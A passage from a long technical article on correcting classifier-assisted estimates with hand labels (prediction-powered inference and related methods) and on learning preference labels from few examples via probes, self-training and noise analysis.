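The standard error, the square root of the variance, measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true share, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. For a category with a share of 31%, about that of Wisdom/Knowledge, the standard error from 6,501 hand labels alone is √(0.31 × 0.69 / 6,501), or 0.57 percentage points. If the classifier is wrong about this category in 10% of texts, with misses and false labels equally common, the variance of f − y is 0.10 and the standard error falls to √(0.10 / 6,501), or 0.39 points. Reaching the same precision with hand labels alone would take about 13,900 of them.

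This leaves out the term Var(f) / N, which would raise the result to about 0.4. A team can ignore the term if it only wants to describe hh-rlhf itself and has run the classifier on all of it, because the count of automatic labels then has no sampling error.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the right answer. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 hand-labelled images with a vision model's predictions and 449 without them. The interval calculated by counting the model's predictions alone missed the true share, and intervals based only on predictions also missed the true value in all their other applications.

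### When the classifier makes the estimate worse

The gain depends on whether f − y varies less than y, which is harder to achieve for rare categories. For a category with a 3% share, the variance of y is 0.029. A classifier with 88% recall and a 4% false-positive rate would mislabel 4.2% of texts, and its estimate would have a standard error 19% larger than an estimate from the hand labels alone.

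The usual remedy is to multiply f by a weight λ in both terms of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Setting λ = 0 ignores the automatic labels, and λ = 1 gives the original method. When N is much larger than n, the best weight is the covariance of f and y divided by the variance of f. For the poor classifier in the example, this weight is 0.40, and it makes the standard error 19% smaller than with hand labels alone.

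Teams have to estimate the best weight from their hand labels, and the estimate can be inaccurate when there are few. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, for normally distributed data, the weighted method helps only if the correlation between predictions and hand labels exceeds 1 / √(n − 2), where n is the number of hand labels. The correlation has to be above 0.2 with 27 hand labels and above 0.1 with 102. Most usable classifiers meet this condition, but one for a very rare or vague category may not.

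### Why training labels can't correct the classifier

The second term of the formula measures how often the classifier is wrong, so it must be calculated on texts that the classifier was not trained on. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model that has memorised its training labels makes no errors on them, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still the biased count. With partial memorisation, the correction is too small. Song and colleagues call this reuse of labels "double-dipping" and show on housing data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow.

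Under this restriction, *Value Imprint* would have only about 1,300 of its 6,501 hand labels for the correction, because its classifier trained on the other 5,200. If the classifier had a 10% error rate, the standard error would be 0.88 points, larger than the 0.57 points from using all 6,501 hand labels without a classifier.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a way to use every label for both training and correction. As in cross-validation, the labelled set is split into parts, and each classifier trains on all but one of them. Its errors on the remaining part go into the correction, and the first term of the formula averages the predictions of all the classifiers on the unlabelled texts. With five parts, each classifier in *Value Imprint* would train on 5,200 records, as the original did, and all 6,501 would contribute to the correction. The standard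 error would return to about 0.39 points. This requires five training runs and five passes over the dataset, which is practical with an encoder model. Records from the same conversation should go into the same part, or some memorisation will remain.

Zrnic and Candès compared this method with setting some labels aside, using satellite images and 319 to 957 field measurements to estimate Amazon deforestation. This method's intervals were narrower and changed less from one random split to the next. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the estimate remains unbiased whatever training method the team uses. They tested a version for treatment effects on a trial that paid 1,000 adults $1,000 a month. Using measured outcomes for 10% of participants and AI-assisted predictions for the rest made the standard errors for 14 outcomes 8% to 26% smaller than using the measured outcomes alone. This gain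 is useful but modest, because people's lives are harder to predict than the topic of a conversation.

### Choosing which texts to hand-label

Prediction-powered inference in its basic form needs a simple random sample, which contains few examples of rare categories. Design-based supervised learning, introduced by Egami and colleagues in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), lets a team choose some texts more often than others, as long as it knows each text's chance of selection and no chance is zero. For every text, the method computes a corrected value:

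ỹ = f(x) + (R / π) × (y − f(x)).

R is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the team would select it for hand labelling. Texts without a hand label keep the classifier's answer. Suppose a text had a 4% chance of selection, and the classifier did not label it Justice but the annotator did. Its corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.04) × 1 = 25, because it stands for 25 similar texts, most of which nobody read.

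Averaging the corrected values gives the class share. If every text has the same chance of selection, this gives essentially the same result as prediction-powered inference. The corrected values can also serve as the outcome in a regression, for instance to test whether conversations about justice are more common in the harmless portion of hh-rlhf or among longer conversations. A single value of 25 cannot serve as a label for its text, so the method helps with totals and comparisons but not with finding or filtering individual records.

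### How often uncorrected labels mislead

Researchers mostly use automatic labels to compare groups, and several recent studies have measured how often the comparison is wrong. For *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They had 18 language models produce 13 million labels and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if human labels led to a different one.

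With GPT-4o, the most reliable of the 18 models, the automatic labels showed a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the real differences and reversed the direction of another 4%. Baumann and colleagues use "hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether accidental or deliberate. They combine these error rates into an overall risk of accidental hacking, which was 31% for GPT-4o, 50% for the smallest models and 53% for labels assigned at random. Higher accuracy lowered the risk, but one task with a weighted F1 of 0.96 still had a risk of 16%. A researcher who deliberately tried every combination of model and prompt in the study could have produced a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference.

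The 31% figure partly reflects a strict standard. If a p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with automatic ones, the result counts as wrong even though the two analyses nearly agree. Errors were most frequent near the 0.05 threshold. The models are also one to two years old, and the more capable ones had a lower risk of error. But Baumann and colleagues found that estimates of the size of real differences were often far off too, by 41% on average even with GPT-4o.

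Errors do most damage when they are more common in one group than in the other. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated a drug study with 10,000 patient records and a true effect of 1.0. Labels with 15% random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two other sets of labels were 94% accurate, but their estimates were further from the true effect. One set missed side effects mainly in treated patients and gave 0.37, and the other missed them mainly in untreated patients and gave 1.43. In real data from Russian state television, two of eight models reversed the original finding about how the news credits officials.

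Researchers have fewer settings to choose with a trained classifier than with a prompted model, so it is harder to manipulate the results deliberately. The classifier can still make more errors in one group than in another. For example, if the *Value Imprint* classifier missed justice more often in long conversations, short and long conversations would appear to differ even if they didn't.

### Objections to the corrections

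Baumann and colleagues also tested design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, which has people label the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. Mixing human and automatic labels without correction produced false findings in 30–38% of cases. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5%. But the correction methods raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no automatic ones gave an overall risk of error of about 20%, lower on average than any method that included a language model.

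Part of this loss is unavoidable. A share of 31% estimated from 100 hand labels has a standard error of 4.6 points, and adding a classifier with a 10% error rate lowers it only to 3.2. Both errors are too large to detect small differences between groups. The uncorrected analyses found more of these differences because they treated thousands of doubtful labels as certain, but for the same reason they also found many that didn't exist. The comparison with human labels alone is more worrying, since adding the classifier is supposed to make the corrected estimates more precise. It suggests that in many of these tasks the automatic labels were too inaccurate, or the hand labels too few, for the theoretical gain to appear. A team can check this for its own data by calculating the standard errors of the corrected estimate and the estimate from hand labels alone.

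Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question the corrections' more basic assumption that each text has one true label. They took tasks from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models and three doctoral students label 100 texts for each. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and they tended to disagree on the same texts. Clearer codebooks increased agreement among people and between people and models. They therefore argue that when a text is ambiguous, a label that differs from the hand label should not automatically be treated as a classifier error. They propose reporting a range for the result, based on how much several models disagree.

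Disagreement between annotators affects what a corrected share means more than whether to correct it. Prediction-powered inference estimates the share that a particular group of annotators would find if they labelled everything. That share is well defined even when other annotators would disagree, but its confidence interval does not measure how far another group's answer might differ. If 2% of texts clearly concern justice and another 2% are debatable, a share of 3.1% with a margin of 0.2 points is misleadingly exact.

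A range can also be too wide. In the hh-rlhf audit, allowing either label for each of the roughly 120 disputed conversations out of 400 could produce a very wide range, even though the two sets of human labels gave nearly the same totals.

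## Can a classifier learn from a few labels which response people prefer?

People who choose between two responses usually don't follow a codebook, so a classifier has to learn what makes one response better than another from their choices alone. Researchers have tried this with as few as nine labelled pairs per person and as many as 175,000 in total.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these classifiers work like the reward models described earlier. They give each response a score r and use the Bradley–Terry formula, P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each one-point increase in r(A) − r(B) multiplies the odds of A being preferred by e, or about 2.7.

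To label a new pair, the classifier scores both responses, marks the higher-scoring one as chosen and records the estimated probability that people prefer it as its confidence. If the scores are 1.4 and 0.9, the first response is chosen with 62% confidence. A small labelled set can be enough because the classifier learns what people like in a response. For example, if it learns from 500 pairs that people dislike evasive answers, it can apply this to pairs on any subject.

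The formula can't represent circular preferences, because no set of scores fits people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Its predictions also depend only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 points to the scores of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the prediction, so scores for different prompts are not necessarily comparable.

With plenty of data, the probabilities can be accurate. Bai and colleagues found that scorers trained on the helpful portion of their data were very well calibrated, while those trained on both portions were slightly underconfident. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about the same amount. But they had tens of thousands of comparisons, and the methods below start with far fewer or try to get more out of the ones they have.

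### A linear probe trained on 500 pairs

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, or activations, for every token. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, used these vectors to turn 500 labelled pairs into labels for up to 50,000 more:

1. Run the language model on the prompt followed by one response, and record the activations of the last token in three layers near the middle. Repeat with the other response.
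2. Train a linear probe, f(h) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector. Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, by minimising −log f(h chosen) − log(1 − f(h rejected)) over the labelled pairs.
3. Compute f for both responses in every unlabelled pair, and label the response with the higher value as chosen.
4. Train a language model on the newly labelled pairs with DPO or a similar method.

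Training the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. Labelling the large dataset as a separate step adds about 70% to the time needed for preference optimisation, although a program could label and optimise in the same pass.

The probe trains on single responses, but it was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate at deciding whether a single response was chosen or rejected than at picking the winner of a pair. This makes sense because activations also reflect the prompt, and comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels much of that influence. When Galatolo and Beloucif averaged activations over the prompt as well as the response, the difference between chosen and rejected responses disappeared.

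They also checked whether the language model might have memorised the preference labels during pretraining. Llama 2 came out four months before the Nectar dataset, and a probe on its activations still picked the preferred response in 78.3% of Nectar pairs.

### How accurate are the labels?

The table compares the probe with two alternatives. For the first, a classifier head, the team fine-tuned the language model itself on the same 500 pairs. The second is a prompted judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses using a list of criteria.

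| Labeller | hh-rlhf | Nectar | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 75.3% | 62.1% |
| Classifier head on Qwen 3 0.6B | 56.5% | 85.5% | 57.2% |
| Judge: Qwen 3 0.6B | 49.6% | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Judge: Llama 3.2 3B | 48.7% | 66.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge: Gemma 3 4B | 51.2% | 85.0% | 63.4% |
| Judge: Qwen 3 14B | 47.2% | 89.9% | 71.2% |

The probe beats the classifier head on two of the three datasets, but its lead on hh-rlhf is within the margin of error and it trails by ten points on Nectar. The head is slightly more accurate on average (66.4% against 65.0%). The probe's clearest advantage is that it takes much less compute to train.

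A probe's advantage over judges depends on the dataset. The smallest judge, Qwen 3 0.6B, was at chance on every dataset, so its activations contain information about preferences that its answers as a judge don't reflect. The 14-billion-weight judge used no labelled pairs, but it was more accurate on Nectar and UltraFeedback than any probe in the study. The preferences in those two datasets come from GPT-4, and a capable language model's choices will often match another's. Only hh-rlhf records human choices, and the probes reached 58–62% accuracy on it.

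Every judge is close to chance on hh-rlhf, which is surprising given the results in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). There, GPT-5-nano agreed with each of two human annotators on about 75% of 200 comparisons based on hh-rlhf prompts, and the annotators agreed with each other on 78%. Those comparisons used newly written responses, which may be easier to rank because both answers in the original pairs are often poor. The low scores may therefore have as much to do with hh-rlhf's labels as with the judges. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Song, Watson and colleagues used language models to look for mislabelled pairs in hh-rlhf's test set. On the pairs that these models confirmed as errors, models trained on preferences disagreed with the recorded label 73–83% of the time.

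Galatolo and Beloucif argue that 60% is close to the limit for hh-rlhf because annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. That figure, from Bai and colleagues, is not a ceiling, and it measures agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers rather than among the crowdworkers who produced the labels.

As in the hh-rlhf audit, a classifier can match the labels more often than people match each other. If each person gives the settled answer to a pair with probability r, two people agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². This equals 63% when r is about 75.5%, so a classifier that always gave the settled answer would match one person's labels about 75.5% of the time. *TripScore* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to ratings of travel plans. Here, it implies that a probe with 57.7% measured accuracy gives the settled answer in about 65% of pairs. These estimates assume that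 all pairs are equally difficult, which is unlikely, but the probe still has considerable room to improve.

The statistics on the activations also make the signal look stronger than it is. Galatolo and Beloucif report that the average activations of chosen and rejected responses are 2.6 to 3.8 standard deviations apart, which they call very substantial. If the activations were measured on a single scale, a cut-off could classify about 90% of responses correctly with a gap of 2.6. The probe does much worse, probably because small chance differences across a thousand or more dimensions add up to a large gap.

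The probe may use response length as a cue. Its errors on hh-rlhf and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs whose responses had similar lengths. Keeping only the most confident labels barely improved accuracy, so the team labelled every pair.

### Does training on the labels help?

Galatolo and Beloucif tested whether the labels are useful by training five language models on them. Qwen 2.5 14B then judged each trained model's answers against a baseline's on 500 prompts. In the hh-rlhf experiments, Qwen's judgments may not show whether a model has learned what the crowdworkers preferred, because a newer model of the same size and family could not predict hh-rlhf's preferences better than chance.

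One experiment compared a baseline model, trained with DPO directly on 500 to 5,000 of the original hh-rlhf labels, with a model trained on probe labels derived from 500 of those labels. The table shows the probe-label model's wins minus its losses against the baseline, in percentage points. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven or eight points.

| Model | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
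|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

With 500 labels each, the probe-labelled model won more often in four of the five cases, but only two of those leads exceed the margin of error. Galatolo and Beloucif put the point where training directly on the original labels does better at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, though for Gemma it is below 1,000. A team that can collect a few thousand labels should therefore train on them directly, at least with DPO on data like hh-rlhf.

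The crossover might come even earlier with a better-trained baseline. The published settings are a single pass through the data, with 64 pairs per update and a learning rate that rises gradually over the first 100 updates. If the baselines used these settings, 500 pairs gave only eight updates, at no more than 8% of the full learning rate. Even 5,000 pairs gave fewer than 80 updates, compared with about 780 for the 50,000 probe-labelled pairs. The results for Llama 3.2 3B fit with the 500-pair baseline having barely trained. The probe-labelled version won 41% of comparisons against the model trained on 500 original labels, and 42% against the version with no preference training at all. Several passes through the 500 pairs would make a fairer comparison.

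Another experiment varied the number of labels used to train the probe from 10 to 1,000. Performance began to rise after 100 labels. The model trained on the probe's labels won or tied about 77% of comparisons against the model before preference training when the probe had learned from 250 labels, and 81% when it had learned from 500. Gains were smaller after that, so 500 is a reasonable number of labels for training this kind of probe.

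The baseline trained on 50,000 original hh-rlhf labels won 61–67% of comparisons with the probe-labelled model when both used DPO. A more basic test compares the probe's labels with random ones. With DPO on hh-rlhf, training on the probe's labels did better than training on random labels by 3 to 7 points for four models and worse by 3 points for the fifth, all within the margin of error. The gains were larger on Nectar, where the probe's labels are more accurate, and reached 29 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

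### Ties and the claim that IPO is robust

Galatolo and Beloucif also tested three alternatives to DPO and concluded that one of them, IPO, is the least affected by the probe's errors. DPO keeps rewarding the model for widening the chosen response's lead over the rejected one, whereas IPO trains it towards a lead of fixed size. With IPO on hh-rlhf, Qwen 3 14B trained on the probe's labels won 85% of comparisons against the version trained on 50,000 original labels.

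Many of the other results look good mainly because the study reports wins and ties together. On UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on probe labels had a "win+tie" rate of 74% against the version trained on original labels, but it won only 1% of comparisons, tied 73% and lost 26%. Label smoothing, which treats every label as possibly wrong during training, raised the win+tie rate of a small model trained with DPO from 37% to 67%, but raised its win rate only from 17% to 25%.

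The comparison with random labels is more damaging, because with IPO on Nectar and UltraFeedback the probe-labelled models lost to the randomly labelled ones in all ten cases. The probe-labelled Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback won 2% of comparisons and lost 92%. The probe's labels on these datasets are clearly better than chance, so the training itself must have harmed the models. Random labels change a model little because they pull it in opposite directions, but consistent labels can change it so much that it produces broken text. Galatolo and Beloucif observed broken outputs in some IPO runs on hh-rlhf. A tie between the probe-labelled and original-labelled models is not evidence of robustness if both are damaged.

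A small human evaluation seems to support using probe labels with IPO, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. Four annotators preferred the probe-labelled Llama 3.2 3B to the version trained on the original labels in 76.2% of comparisons, with 4.8% ties and 19.0% losses. Galatolo and Beloucif say this agrees with the automatic judge, but the judge's results for the same pairing were 34% wins and 45% losses. They also say each result comes from 250 comparisons, which can't produce these percentages. The percentages match 16 wins, one tie and four losses out of 21, or a multiple of those counts. With DPO, people preferred the same model's probe-labelled and randomly labelled versions equally often, at 28.1% each.

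### Preferences that differ from the usual ones

The strongest reason to use a probe is to learn the preferences of groups that existing models serve poorly. A judge tends to apply the preferences it learned in training, whereas a probe can learn from a few hundred choices by members of the group.

Galatolo and Beloucif examined this with PRISM, the preference dataset with participants from 75 countries. In the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses were clearly different. In the released version, which had also had alignment training (instruction tuning and preference optimisation), the difference was much smaller or absent. For the standard datasets, alignment training increased the distance between the averages by up to 40%. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment training erases information about less common preferences and that aligned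 models are therefore poor judges of them.

This is plausible, but the evidence for PRISM is a plot without accuracy figures. Distance is also a weak guide to accuracy, since probe accuracy on the standard datasets usually changed by less than three points after alignment training, even where the distance grew considerably. To support the conclusion, the study would need to report probe accuracy on PRISM before and after alignment training, and test aligned models as judges of PRISM's pairs.

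The team also trained models for one PRISM group, people aged 18 to 24 in Africa. They trained a probe on 500 of the group's labels, used it to label about 27,000 pairs, and trained models on those pairs. For the baseline, they trained directly on all of the group's own labelled examples. In six of eight comparisons, the models trained on the probe's labels gave answers that were more similar than the baseline's to the responses the group had preferred, by as much as 29%. But this similarity mostly reflects style and subject, and no one from the group judged the new answers.

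### Training in rounds on a model's own labels

The probe labels a dataset once, whereas in self-training a model labels new data, trains on those labels and then labels again. A model that trained on all its own labels would mostly learn to repeat them, but keeping only the confident ones can add information. For example, if a scorer has learned that people prefer clearly structured responses, the responses it confidently chooses may also tend to be more accurate. Training on those choices can teach it to recognise accuracy when two responses are equally well structured.

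He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, applied this idea to reward models that read both responses together and output "A" or "B". This design avoids the Bradley–Terry assumption that each response has a fixed score. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on the labelled pairs.
2. Use it to label all the unlabelled pairs.
3. Keep the pairs where its confidence is at least 80%, and add them to the labelled ones.
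4. Train again on the combined set, and repeat from step 2.

The data were about 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets. Llama 3 8B started with 43,750 labels and Gemma 2B with 175,000, so these seed sets are small only compared with the full dataset. PairRM, an encoder model that its developers had already trained to predict preferences, started with no new labels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners, and on "Chat Hard", one of its four categories.

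| Stage | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, Chat Hard | PairRM, average | PairRM, Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 68.8% | 40.8% | 58.0% | 53.3% |
| Round 1 | 79.0% | 52.9% | 68.7% | 43.2% |
| Round 2 | 82.8% | 64.0% | 69.0% | 38.4% |
| Round 3 | 84.2% | 59.2% | 70.1% | 43.0% |
| Trained on all labels | 86.2% | 65.4% | – | – |

Llama gained almost all of the benefit that the missing labels would have provided. PairRM's average also rose, mainly because of a large gain in the safety category, but its accuracy on Chat Hard fell below chance. He et al. explain that longer answers tend to win in the ordinary chat category and simpler ones in Chat Hard, so a small model that improves on one can get worse on the other. Gemma's Chat Hard accuracy fell earlier, from 50% to 36% during training on the labelled data, and stayed there through three rounds of self-training, which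 did not correct the bias the labels had introduced.

### Spread Preference Annotation

Self-training can also label responses that the model writes itself. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, started with 2,000 labelled pairs, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train the language model on the 2,000 pairs with DPO.
2. Have it write two responses to each of 8,000 new prompts.
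3. Score each response by β · log(p / p_init), where p is its probability under the current model and p_init its probability under the model before any preference training. Label the higher-scoring response as chosen.
4. Train on the new pairs with DPO, giving less certain labels to the 10% of pairs most likely to be wrong.
5. Repeat with 20,000 more prompts, and then with another 30,000.

The score in step 3 is the one DPO uses internally, so no separate reward model is needed. It measures how much preference training has raised the probability of a response. Dividing by p_init matters because a fluent but ordinary response can be very probable under both models.

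Kim and colleagues evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's on 805 instructions. Because the judge favours long answers, the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for length.

| Model based on Mistral 7B | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 4.7% | 7.6% |
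| DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| Spread Preference Annotation, three rounds | 21.1% | 15.4% |
| Zephyr, trained on all UltraFeedback labels | 10.0% | 11.8% |

Self-training therefore beat a similar model trained on thirty times as many labels, but part of the gain came from longer responses. Compared with DPO on the seed data, the raw win rate nearly tripled, while the length-controlled rate rose by 70%. With Llama 3 8B, the raw rate rose from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%. In Mistral's third round, the raw rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%.

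The seed labels don't account for the whole gain either. In a separate test that started from an existing instruction-tuned model and used no preference labels, the length-controlled win rate still rose from 10.1% to 11.6%. More seed labels did help, with the rate after two rounds rising from 10.4% with about 500 pairs to 16.2% with 2,000 and 18.5% with about 6,000. GPT-4 both supplied these labels and judged the responses on AlpacaEval, so the results show that a small number of GPT-4's preferences can improve a model substantially, but they are weaker evidence that a small number of human preferences would do the same.

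### Learning from single responses

Unlabelled pairs of responses are easy to generate, but single responses are even more common because developers already have large collections of questions with one good answer each. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a score threshold to label these single responses as winning or losing.

The method scores each response in proportion to the average log-probability that the model in training gives its tokens. At each stage, it estimates how scores are distributed among the chosen and the rejected responses in the labelled pairs, then sets the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of these responses. An unlabelled response counts as a win if it scores above the threshold and as a loss if it scores below. Training starts with the labelled pairs alone and gradually gives the unlabelled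 responses more weight.

The two seed sets contained 611 and 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback, and each was used with 20,786 single responses from UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. With 611 pairs, Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 26.7%, compared with 18.2% with Spread Preference Annotation and 14.9% with semi-supervised reward modelling. With 6,113 pairs, it reached 30.0%. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 3 8B, which scored 14.8% with 611 pairs, just below the 14.9% with semi-supervised reward modelling.

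Some of the gain probably comes from the UltraChat answers, which are detailed and well organised. A model that learns to imitate them will do better with the judge even if the threshold is a poor indicator of preferences. A toy experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which the shorter of two words is always preferred, also suggests that gains can come from something other than the preference labels. With ten labelled pairs, half of them deliberately reversed, the method reached 75.7% accuracy, while the methods without unlabelled data reached 57–59%. Labels that are wrong half the time contain essentially no information about the preference, so the advantage must come from the unlabelled data or from assumptions built into the method.

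### Labels for individual users

People can want different responses, and one person rarely supplies more than a few dozen labels. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared pool of single responses to train a reward model for each user. The same response can count as a win for one user and a loss for another.

This requires scores that are comparable between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would label both responses to the first prompt as wins and both responses to the second as losses. *PerSPL* adds a penalty during training equal to the square of the pair's average score,

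((r(chosen) + r(rejected)) / 2)²,

which pulls each pair's scores towards opposite sides of zero. In the example, perfect centring would give 0.5 and −0.5 for both prompts, and a threshold of zero would then label all four responses correctly.

The method next uses each user's labelled pairs to estimate how likely that user is to choose a response with a given score. It labels the responses in the pool that are clearly likely or unlikely to be chosen, and leaves out the rest. The reward model then trains again from random weights on both kinds of label, and the cycle repeats.

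The penalty turned out to be essential. In tests on two datasets, adding the pool without the penalty lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points for users in the original training set. With the penalty, the pool raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. This table shows the main results, with accuracy for users in the original training set and for new ones:

| Dataset | Labelled pairs per user (original / new) | PerSPL | Best earlier method |
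|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users) | 45 / 9 | 95.7% / 95.5% | 94.6% / 94.0% |
| HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | 50 / 10 | 71.6% / 71.2% | 70.7% / 70.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 100 / 50 | 70.7% / 70.1% | 70.0% / 69.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 25 / 12 | 83.0% / 81.0% | 81.3% / 78.4% |

The gains are real but small, and the few labels build on extensive earlier training. *PerSPL* uses vectors from Skywork-Reward-V2, the reward model trained on millions of pairs, which already reached 80.3% and 76.9% on Chatbot Arena without any personal labels. So the personal labels only have to show how a user differs from the average.

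The benefit also shrinks when the pool differs from the labelled data. In a test with 20% of the labels deliberately reversed, the pool added 3.2 points when its responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones, and 0.7 points when they all came from different models.

### How self-training can reinforce its errors

*Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the term confirmation bias for cases where a model trains on its own wrong labels, which strengthens the errors that produced them. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, but a scorer trained on a few hundred labels relies too much on length. It might choose the longer response in 80% of new pairs, and in 95% of the pairs where it is most confident. If the next round trains mainly on those confident pairs, length will predict the labels almost perfectly, and the new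 pairs contain no human choices that could correct this.

The usual remedy is a confidence threshold, which removes low-confidence labels. *GRAM-R²* (2025), which has a reward model write a reason for each choice, filters out unreliable labels and poor reasons to stop errors from spreading between rounds. *ConsistRM* (2026) averages the labels that a model gave the same item in earlier rounds and combines that average with the current label. Both approaches help with labels that change from one round to the next. They help much less with a stable bias, such as one towards longer responses, because the model repeats the error with high confidence. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026), which combines a few human judgements of images with many synthetic ones, notes that a biased labeller's errors lean in one direction, unlike random noise.

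Keeping the human labels in every round limits the drift, by an amount that depends on how heavily they are weighted. In *PerSPL*, they account for 60–80% of the weight in the main training objective. In the method by Lee and colleagues, their weight falls during training towards their share of the data, which is about 3% with 611 pairs. Lee and colleagues argue that the early emphasis on human labels keeps the model from reinforcing wrong labels, and their plots show the scores of winning and losing responses moving apart during training. But the scores would also move apart if the model were becoming more confident in its own errors, so the plots can't rule out confirmation bias.

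A better test is to keep some human-labelled pairs out of training and measure accuracy on them after every round, with a separate score for pairs in which people chose the shorter response. This is difficult with a small seed set. If a team sets aside 200 of its 500 labels, it can measure an accuracy of about 60% only to within seven points, so it could miss a gradual decline. Measuring it to within three points takes about 1,000 labelled pairs, twice as many as Galatolo and Beloucif used to train their probe.

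## What do wrong labels do to a model trained on them, and what helps?

Wrong labels are common in preference data. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20–40% noise, whether people or language models did the labelling. The linear probe disagreed with the recorded label on about 40% of hh-rlhf pairs. A model can still learn from such data, but how well it learns depends on the error rate and, even more, on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

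### What random errors cost

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and chance reverses each label with probability e, independently of everything else. The share of labels in favour of A is then

q = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p), which gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½).

If 70% of people prefer A and 40% of labels are reversed, 54% of the labels favour A. The distance from an even split shrinks from 20 points to 4, but the chance variation in a sample of labels stays about the same. Chance variation falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a signal one fifth as large takes 25 times as many labels. In general, when a fraction e of labels is reversed, each label carries about (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one.

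| Accuracy of the labels | Error rate e | (1 − 2e)² | Clean labels that 50,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.81 | 40,500 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.64 | 32,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 18,000 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 | 8,000 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.04 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for randomly flipped labels. The rule is most accurate when people are nearly evenly split. If 90% of them prefer A, a label with a 40% error rate carries only about 1.5% of the information in a clean one, rather than the 4% given by the rule.

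The figure for 60% accuracy is close to what Galatolo and Beloucif found. Their models trained on 50,000 probe labels did about as well as models trained on 1,000 to 2,500 original labels. At probe accuracies of 58% to 62%, the 50,000 labels would be equivalent to between 1,300 and 2,900 original ones.

The match may be partly luck. The formula requires independent errors, which cancel out over many pairs, but a probe applies one fixed rule and makes the same mistake on every similar pair. All 50,000 labels also come from 500 human ones, so they can't contain more information about the crowdworkers' preferences than those 500 and whatever the language model had already learned. The crossover might also come sooner with better-trained baselines. Training on 5,000, 25,000 and 50,000 labels from the same probe could show whether the errors are independent. The value of the labels would keep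 growing in proportion to their number if they are, but the gains should soon level off if the errors follow a pattern.

### When the errors follow a pattern

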